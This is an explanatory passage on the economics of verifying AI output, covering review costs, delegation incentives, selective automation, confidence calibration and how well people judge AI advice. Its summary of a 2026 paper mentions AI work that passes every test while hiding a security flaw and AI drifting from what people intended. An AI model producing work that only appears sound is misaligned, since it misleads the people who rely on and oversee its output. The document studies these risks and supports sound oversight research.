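Lijo tested part of this with a single AI model that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it gave a rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Because the reviewer was an AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, the test is weak evidence of how people behave.

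Checking an output also takes time the reviewer could have spent on something else. At four minutes each, 1,000 letters take 67 hours to read. A team of three has 24 working hours a day, enough for 360 letters, so it has to start with those where a check saves the most. If managers demand that the team read everything, each letter gets less attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

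*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) also accounts for delay. While a reviewer reads one draft, every other task in the queue waits, so each minute of checking delays more tasks as the queue grows. A sensible reviewer responds by checking only the riskier drafts. In one numerical example, as risky drafts become more common, the level of risk at which a draft is worth checking rises from about 11% to 33%. Even reviewers who are neither lazy nor complacent therefore pass more drafts unread when more of the drafts are bad.

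Errors that aren't caught come back later as extra work. In another example, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of tasks return for long repairs. These repairs delay the tasks waiting behind them, so waiting times increase unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time. A manager who looked only at the average time per task would see an improvement and miss any increase in waiting.

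### When averages mislead

All these calculations compare average costs with average savings. That is reasonable for a thousand similar letters whose errors are independent and can be fixed, but much less reasonable otherwise.

Some harm is irreversible. A company can pay the rest later if a letter offers a customer too little money, but payment may not undo the harm if a letter wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a medicine. The company could enter a very large figure for L, but its decision would be based on a guess.

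*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes fixed limits instead. People first classify each item by what would happen if it were wrong. A date might matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a legal deadline. They then set a maximum error rate for each critical item, and good results on other items cannot make up for exceeding it. Without such limits, a system that always gets nine of ten equally weighted items right and always gets the tenth wrong scores 90%, which beats a system that scores 80% on every item, even if the tenth item is the number of the account that receives the money. Under the proposal, a system that exceeds any limit may not process documents by itself, and its owners may not loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

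Errors can also arrive together. Suppose the 900 routine letters are all correct on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth day a faulty template makes every one of them wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, and the rule still advises against checking, since a $4 check averts only $2.10. But reading just ten letters before the batch goes out would almost certainly expose the bad template. It would cost $40 a day and prevent a $270,000 loss every hundred days, or $2,700 a day on average. The rule goes wrong here because it values each check only for the letter in question, when one wrong letter is a warning about the other 899. This is one reason for random audit samples even among outputs that aren't worth checking individually. (Reading ten letters won't help if the mistake is one that the reviewer can't recognise.)

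Rare, very large losses cause a different problem, because a year's records may not include one. Suppose most wrong letters cost $200, but one in 10,000 leads to a $1 million loss. The average is then about $300, as before. With 20 wrong letters a day and 250 working days, the company makes 5,000 errors a year, so it has about a 61% chance of going a year without a large loss. If it estimated L from such a year's records, it would get $200 and conclude that checking everything wasn't worth it.

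Checking 300 outputs without finding an error would also be far too few here. That gave the insurer fair grounds to believe that the error rate on food claims was below 1%, but to support a rate below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean checks, and more if many letters came from the same template.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far, we have assumed that the company pays for both the checks and the mistakes. In practice, the person who decides whether to check often bears only some of the damage. Suppose avoiding the effort of reading a letter is worth $4 to a clerk, and avoiding the embarrassment of a wrong letter is worth only $5. Even if she were certain that the letter was wrong, her 70% chance of finding the error would be worth only $3.50 to her, so she wouldn't read it.

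Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this conflict mathematically. The worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result, and the employer has its own stake in the outcome. Workers in the model make no errors of judgment, yet some delegate more and check less than is good for the employer. Workers who differ very slightly in checking skill can behave completely differently, because each does best by delegating either every task of a given kind or none. A better AI can leave the employer worse off if it leads a worker to stop checking. Teaching workers to judge AI more accurately wouldn't solve this, because the workers in the model already judge it correctly.

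The same conflict arises between a company and its customers. Suppose the letter company bears only $50 of each $300 loss and customers bear the rest. Checking the 100 risky letters would save the company $385 but cost it $400, so it stops checking them, even though the checks would avert $2,310 of losses. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Legal liability is one way to make the company pay for the losses its customers bear.

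### The argument of *Some Simple Economics of AGI*

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to carry out, economic growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can afford to verify.

The model ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest to automate. The cost of having AI do a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, and firms automate the task when this is less than a person's wage. If computing power doubles, so does the share of tasks worth automating, up to 100%.

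Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verifying a task as the wage multiplied by the feedback delay, divided by the verifier's experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years. They count this wait as a cost, even if the checking itself takes an hour, because the verifier is answerable for the result until the outcome is known. A firm verifies a task only when the cost is within its *verification budget*, the most it is willing to pay for safety.

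Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experts are scarce and charge more. If an expert with twice a colleague's experience checks an output in half the time but earns three times as much, the expert's check costs 50% more. Firms may therefore be unwilling to pay for an expert on the work that most needs one.

Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". More computing power brings more tasks into this zone because it lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of human verification. Automation also makes verification more expensive by removing the routine work through which people gain experience. If firms use AI to check AI, a checker that resembles the system it checks is likely to miss the same errors.

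A firm in the model decides how much to spend on verification by weighing the cost against the damage it will have to pay for. If others bear all the damage, it spends as little as it can. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm the "Trojan Horse" externality because bad work looks like good work until the feedback arrives. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. They calculate the harm by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share nobody verifies and by how far the AI departs from what people intended. If 40% of 1,000 hours of AI work is unverified and the departure is 10%, the equivalent of 40 hours goes into work that only appears useful.

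These formulas imply several results. The share of AI work that people verify can never exceed the share they have the resources to verify. If automation removes practice and nothing replaces it, experience settles at a lower level. Larger verification budgets, more training and faster feedback all increase the amount of work that people can verify. These deductions are sound, but they follow almost directly from how the formulas are set up.

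The model's more alarming conclusions depend on its assumptions. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that AI drifts further from people's intentions as the gap between automation and verification widens, and that having AI check AI makes this drift much worse, but neither effect is estimated from data. Most importantly, computing power appears in the formula for automation but not in the one for human verification, so the gap widens largely because of how the model is set up. Under the same equations, the gap would narrow if better tools shortened feedback delays quickly enough. Catalini and colleagues accept that tools can shorten these delays, and note that people can already check a mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without understanding how the AI found it.

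The claim about firms' incentives is more secure because it doesn't depend on the assumptions about drift or computing power. The break-even rule alone explains why the letter company stopped checking once customers bore most of the loss. However, the paper only sketches the firm's decision and leaves the full treatment to a later version.

Early responses described the paper more than they tested it. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 447*, called it "fun" and an example of taking the prospect of such an economy seriously. Farsight, in *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, praised the paper's clarity about the problems of AI at scale but joked that it "fails its titular promise of simplicity".

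Other economic models from 2026 suggest where it may be wrong or incomplete. *Redrawing the AI Map* likewise finds that high verification costs discourage firms from assembling work from outside AI services. But it adds that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools, this obstacle should shrink as the tools improve. Whether verification costs stay high therefore depends partly on investment, and may differ between fields such as software and corporate strategy.

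*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that verification is probably not the only limit. Even a perfect check that instantly showed whether an answer was right would not show what the right answer is. Someone still has to specify what is wanted in each new situation, so human effort keeps growing with the amount of new work, though easier checking slows that growth. A company that could check its letters perfectly would still need people to decide what to offer a customer whose complaint fits no existing policy.

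*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares unverifiable AI work to used cars, the economist George Akerlof's example of goods whose quality is hidden from buyers. If AI can produce convincing certificates of quality, buyers can't tell sound work from fraudulent work, and both sell at the same price. A careful company then can't recover the cost of its checks by charging more. Murray reports that Catalini's remedy is to change incentives and invest in tools for monitoring outputs. Catalini doubts that limits on how firms use AI would survive competition.

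## Which cases should go to a person?

A person who takes over a case from an AI system can make the result worse. The letter company's reviewers caught 70% of errors in every kind of letter, so the main question was whether their time was worth the money. Real reviewers are good at some cases and poor at others, and they may decide differently when they can see the AI's answer. Under *selective automation*, the AI decides the cases in which it is reliable and people decide the rest. To divide the cases well, an organisation has to know where people would do better than the AI, because some of the cases the AI handles badly are just as hard for people.

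### Comparing the person with the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky turn this comparison into a rule that an organisation can estimate from data. The paper deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true.

Suppose the AI gives each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true, so 80% of the statements at x = 0.8 are true. Someone who follows the AI calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below, and is correct with probability max(x, 1 − x). That probability is 80% at x = 0.8 and 90% at x = 0.1, but only 50% at x = 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss.

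Now suppose a person sees x, looks into the statement and makes the decision. V(x) is the chance that she decides correctly. The rule follows directly:

- Where V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x), automate the decision.
- Where V(x) is higher, give the decision to the person.

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI on average, because she could copy its answer whenever she had nothing better to go on. Automation therefore improves accuracy only if people overrule the AI when they shouldn't. If they don't make that mistake, automation might still save them time.

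The rule for checking letters follows the same logic if we ignore the cost of checking. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and spoils 1% of good letters improves a letter, on average, only if its chance of being wrong is above about 1.4%. Agarwal and colleagues count only accuracy, so under their rule a case goes to a person whenever that improves accuracy at all. If the reviewer's time costs money, fewer cases are worth sending.

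To use the rule, an organisation has to know V(x) for every x. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she receives, not on its wording or on which other cases the AI has kept. If that holds, one experiment in which people see all the AI's assessments is enough to predict the results of untried policies.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 41,969 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims drawn from Wikipedia that annotators had labelled true or false. Of these statements, 65.4% were true. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access and calibrated its scores using the known answers. Participants were American adults from Prolific, an online panel. Each saw a statement, the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of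 winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were right 73.5% of the time, while following the AI would have been right 73.3% of the time. Although these averages were similar, people did better than the AI when x was between about 0.33 and 0.69, so those were the cases to send to them. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than following the AI. At x = 0.81 they were right 79% of the time, slightly worse than following it, and at x = 0.24 they were right 73% of the time, compared with 76% for following it.

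People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. Spending less time makes sense when the AI is almost certainly right, but only if the person then accepts its answer, and participants often didn't.

The second stage tested five policies. The team named them on 30 August 2024 in an amendment to its registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), so it couldn't choose them after seeing the results. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight per policy. The times below are averages over all statements, with zero for those the AI decided.

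| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad assessments | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
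| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |

Selective automation was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and it took less than half the human time. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. People who decided every case with the AI's help were one point less accurate than the AI alone.

The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of these results. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be easier for people. If so, a person's accuracy depends on more than the probability she sees, and the method's main assumption is only approximately true. The predictions could be further off in work where people and the AI find the same cases easy.

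### Why the AI's assessment added so little

Showing people the AI's assessment of the cases sent to them raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The AI had already decided the cases in which it was confident. In the rest, its estimate of the probability that a statement was true was close to 0.5, and learning that it was 0.45 rather than 0.60 did little to help people get the answer right.

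The AI's assessment helped much more when people decided every case, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from cases where the AI was confident, and automating those cases helped more than giving people advice on them. Three broad assessments, averaging 0.24, 0.57 and 0.81, worked as well as exact probabilities.

Whether to show people the AI's assessment at all depends on the shape of V, the curve relating their accuracy to the probability the AI reports. People were right 73% of the time when the AI reported 0.24 and 79% of the time when it reported 0.81, an average of 76%. If the AI had mixed those two groups of cases equally and reported only the average probability, about 0.53, people's accuracy would have been close to the 62% they achieved at 0.5. More precise information helps here because the curve bends upwards. In another workplace, confident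 advice might make people so careless that the curve bends downwards, and hiding some of the advice would then improve accuracy.

The experiment suggests that telling the claims officer "the software is 58% sure" adds little. Her summary also contains the outage record and the policy terms, which would take her time to find. Participants received only a probability, so the experiment didn't test the value of giving people such evidence in uncertain cases.

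People might overrule a good AI because they distrust it or because they are overconfident in their own evidence. Either could produce the same V. To distinguish the two, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers of people working without the AI to estimate how reliable people's own evidence was. They then compared the weight people gave each source with the weight it deserved. In a simple version of this analysis, where the correct weight for each source is about 1, participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would raise it by only 0.1.

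This analysis was not in the registered plan, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. But participants' answers alone also showed overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Seeing the correct answer after every statement didn't fix this. Professionals may differ, since an earlier experiment with radiologists found that they distrusted the AI and were not overconfident.

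Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it would improve accuracy only while people took the reports at face value. In their example, the AI reports 100% whenever its real figure is at least 75%, and 0% whenever it is 32% or less. Accuracy would reach 74.7% if people believed these reports, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the reports really meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest reports.

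### What happens with a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues ran 5,000 of the statements through GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and calculated how the division of work would change. They did not repeat the experiment with people, so the figures below are predictions that combine each AI's assessments with the V they measured in 2024.

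| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything, seeing its assessment | Selective automation | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Sending the right cases to people is predicted to improve on full automation by 2.3 points with GPT-4o and 0.4 points with Sol and web search, both calculated from unrounded numbers. Out of 1,000 statements, people would decide 455 with GPT-4o and get about 23 more right than the AI would alone. With Sol, they would decide 139 and get about four more right, or one more for every 35 decisions. Most of the remaining cases lie near the edges of the band, where people are barely better than the AI.

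Having people decide every case now looks much worse. They would be right on 83.0% of statements, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone, which means 34 more errors per 1,000 statements. An organisation might still want people to decide for other reasons, such as a legal duty, but on these figures it would lose accuracy.

These predictions are weak because they assume human behaviour won't change. People might defer more to an AI with a better reputation. The cases left for them may also be harder. Participants had a search link and GPT-4o couldn't look anything up, so part of their advantage probably came from web access. A statement that leaves Sol uncertain after a web search is likely to be difficult for someone with Google and 45 seconds. The gain from human help would then be even smaller than 0.4 points.

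Sol is also probably more accurate than its score suggests. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, its real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but when an AI is this accurate, mistakes in the labels have a large effect on its measured error rate.

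### From Wikipedia to professional work

The band from 0.33 to 0.69 is specific to these participants and statements. It should be wider for specialists who know more than the AI and narrower for those who overrule it too readily. An employer would have to measure V for its own staff, but it may not need a separate band for each person. When Agarwal and colleagues split participants by measures such as effort and earlier performance, giving each group its own policy improved predicted accuracy by at most half a point.

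Professional work also has more than two possible answers. The method extends to a choice among several categories, but V then depends on the probability of each category, and estimating those probabilities takes much more data. For a letter or a contract, an organisation could classify each draft as fit or unfit to send and measure how often drafts are fit after a person has handled them. This measure would not distinguish a poor letter from a disastrous one.

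The experiment also counted both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, wrongly paying it costs $5,000, and wrongly refusing it costs $500. The expected loss is $1,000 from paying and $400 from refusing, so software that minimised expected losses would refuse a claim that is probably honest. Few insurers would want software to do that by itself, which is a good reason to send the claim to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes the cost of each kind of mistake, and of human review, in the choice of cut-off.

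All of this requires knowing the right answers for at least a sample of cases. Without them, an organisation can't estimate V(x) or tell whether x is calibrated. Annotators had already checked and labelled the Wikipedia statements, so the team could compare the participants' decisions with the labels. But an insurer may never learn that a claim it paid was false, and nobody can say for certain what would have happened if a lawyer had given different advice.

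### What a confidence score has to do

An AI's stated confidence is a poor starting point for deciding which cases should go to a person. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. This is the wrong pattern for selective automation, because hard cases most need a low score.

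Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random among four options and always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The paper emphasises that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is a weak finding, because that model and the one ranked best calibrated both scored 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

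An organisation can compare scores with past results and correct those that are consistently too high, as Agarwal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But to be useful, a calibrated score also has to *discriminate*, which means being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

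Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that confidence scores can be fairly well calibrated and still be of little use for deciding which answers to accept without review. They tested a small open model on questions that were nearly all about a given passage of text, and it answered 81% correctly. They then measured the share of answers an organisation could accept without review if 95% of the accepted answers had to be right. The share was 0.5% when the model graded its own answers in a separate step, and zero when it gave a confidence figure along with each answer. Both kinds of score had an average calibration error of about 7 percentage points, but most of the scores clustered around the model's overall accuracy.

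Alves and Vermeersch also trained a simple add-on to estimate, from the model's internal state, whether each answer was right. Its scores were initially off by 22 points on average, but they still allowed 62.1% of the answers to be released at the same standard. Rescaling reduced the calibration error to less than one point. Rescaling the model's own scores could not have made them better at separating answers to release from answers to hold back, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

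*READY or Not* (2026) points out that an organisation that only wants a cut-off needs a score that ranks cases correctly by risk, but the score doesn't have to be a probability. Agarwal and colleagues' rule does require a probability, because it compares x directly with human accuracy. Even with a simple cut-off, the organisation needs past results to see how many errors get through above it.

Those results may not hold for new kinds of cases. When Alves and Vermeersch applied the same add-on to six sets of questions it hadn't seen in training, the model's accuracy fell to 65%. Among answers above a cut-off of 0.5, the share that were wrong rose from about 5% to 12%. Even with the best new cut-off, chosen using the correct answers, the add-on could release only 20.7% of answers at the 95% standard. These percentages come from one small model and won't apply to a current one, but they are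 another reason for an insurer to repeat its checks when a new kind of claim appears. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a training method that makes confidence more reliable on unfamiliar questions, though some miscalibration remains.

The score also has to cover the whole decision. If an invoice has ten critical fields, the software reads each correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right on only about 90% of invoices (0.99^10). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore calibrates confidence for the complete set of critical facts in a document.

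*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores can identify the cases in which a person would do better than AI. On 952 test questions, on subjects from science to detecting deception, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a few lay participants was right 49.9% of the time. Using calibrated confidence to choose between the two raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

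People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but confidence scores mostly failed to identify those cases. On the deception questions, the scores were no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that when expert players of a question-answering game disagreed with the AI, its confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

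### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have a more direct method called *learning to defer*, in which a system learns from past cases both to make predictions and to recognise which cases an expert should handle. The idea grew out of work in the 1950s on programs that could withhold an answer. In the standard version, which Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed in 2020, the system passes a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right.

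This is close to the rule of Agarwal and colleagues, but the system uses the whole case, not just the AI's confidence. It could learn that a certain doctor is very good at spotting fractures and should see possible fractures even when the AI is fairly confident. But it needs more data. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes, among other things, that the training cases include both the right answer and the expert's answer, and that conditions stay the same after training.

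Agarwal and colleagues object that such methods usually treat human accuracy as fixed, when it depends on what people know about the cases they receive. They compared the two approaches on the policy with three broad assessments. The older approach, using data from people working without the AI, predicted that people would be 61% accurate on statements the AI rated likely false and 74% accurate on those it rated likely true. V predicted 73% and 79%, and the actual figures were 73% and 78%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older approach, which could have done better with data from people who saw the AI's assessments. But it would then have needed a new experiment for each policy, which V avoids. *Who Should Do What?* addresses the same problem with a theoretical model in which people adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy and a coordinator accounts for this when assigning work.

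People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks such changes and sends fewer cases to the expert when the expert is doing badly. In simulations based on the records of three people who had labelled pictures, it was between 0.9 and 3.3 points more accurate than a system that assumed constant performance. Most of the gain came from learning each person's usual pattern in advance. Replaying the labellers' real answers gave similar gains, although for one of them the gain was too small to be sure of.

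The system learns how well an expert is performing only from the cases it sends her. If it stops sending her cases when she tires, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the same records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who gets which case.

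## How well can people tell when an AI is right?

A good rule can send the right claims to an officer, but she still has to decide whether to accept what the AI proposes. An organisation that stops checking every output depends on that judgment, so it needs to measure it. Two rates are enough: the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of incorrect outputs that they reject. Appropriate reliance means that both rates are high.

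Asking staff how much they trust the AI reveals little about how often they accept its right recommendations or reject its wrong ones. Suppose three officers each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. Each accepts 90 and rejects ten, so all three could truthfully say they trust the AI nine times out of ten, even if they rejected different recommendations.

| Officer | Recommendations accepted | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Correct decisions |
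|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 90 | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82 |
| Chloe | 90 | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Anna rejects the ten bad recommendations out of 100. Ben rejects ten at random and catches one bad one. Chloe rejects ten that are clumsily worded but correct. Ben and Chloe would both do better by accepting everything, which would give each of them 90 correct decisions.

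Overall accuracy can mislead too. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the share of correct decisions is

(1 − p) × (share of right outputs accepted) + p × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

When the AI is right 99% of the time, an officer who never catches an error can still score 99%, and catching every error would add only one percentage point. Her employer needs to see how she handles many wrong outputs to know how well she catches errors. Ten are too few, since an officer who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from two to eight of them.

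The share of right outputs someone accepts minus the share of wrong outputs they accept shows whether they can tell the two apart at all. Anna scores 100 points, Chloe scores −11, and Ben scores zero, like anyone who chooses at random.

### Stated trust and delegation

People who trust an AI don't necessarily want to hand work over to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly engineering students in Milan, to inspect an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

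When participants rated their trust one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. But they chose full delegation in only 12% of the 392 trials. Even when they rated their trust at 3 or 4, they chose to check the AI or reject its help 79% of the time.

These were intentions, and participants didn't have to do the checking they promised. An officer with forty claims waiting might promise the same and check far fewer. The study also compared delegation with trust, not with whether the AI was right, so it doesn't measure appropriate reliance. It shows only that a manager can't infer from a trust survey how much work staff would hand over.

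### The radiologist experiment

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment had earlier tested professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. In two of the study's three designs, radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI's estimate. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

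The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Seeing the estimates made them more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did make the radiologists more accurate.

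To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source, using odds instead of probabilities (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4):

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists had a *d* of 0.88, which is nearly right, but a *b* of only 0.26.

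Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of disease from her own reading, and the AI provides independent evidence that is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The correct answer is 50%, but with the estimated weights, she would say 30%.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate, because someone who adjusts an estimate too little in the right direction still improves it. Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that usually leads the AI to report a 60% chance. If the AI reports only 30%, she should lower her estimate. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30% is above the 10% average. In 22.5%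 of readings, treating the AI's estimate as independent implied a change in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI made radiologists' estimates less accurate. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse the same mistake in theory and find that whether AI helps or hinders people depends partly on how far its knowledge overlaps with theirs.

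The lay fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own evidence, so they probably need to learn how often they are wrong, while radiologists need to learn how much the AI adds to what they have already seen. Only 16% of the radiologists surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, so few would have reported a problem.

The AI in that study was an academic system that read only images, so its weights and accuracy don't carry over to current tools. No one's treatment depended on the answers, either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in real practice. An AI checked more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, and radiologists made the diagnosis. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

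As with the code reviewers who approved more over time, this could be learning or habit, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate. Rejecting 12% of the AI's reports is too many if 5% were false and too few if 25% were. Some radiologists still rejected about half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them, and unless their patients differed greatly, the two groups can't both have been right.

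Later scans are of limited help in determining whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the new scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### Are people and AI better together?

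*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early summary of experiments on people working with AI. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so these results partly reflect how well people judged those suggestions.

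Combinations beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI on it. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
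|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People could have achieved the hotel result without any ability to judge when the AI was right. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of reviews and trusted themselves on the rest would also score 69% (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55). But choosing at random between answers that are 81% and 73% accurate can't produce 90% accuracy, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong about the birds. If the suggested explanation is right, staff who lose their skill at a task will also become worse at judging AI on it.

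Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments also tested the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

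The newer evidence undermines the hope that better models would fix the problem by themselves, but the larger shortfall doesn't show that people have become worse at judging AI. The 2024 and 2026 estimates have overlapping margins of error and come from different tasks. A stronger AI is also harder for the combination of person and AI to beat, because every right answer that the person overrules counts against the combination. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now old.

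Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing up the work, but the experiments that divided it may also have differed in other ways.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best one to delegate to

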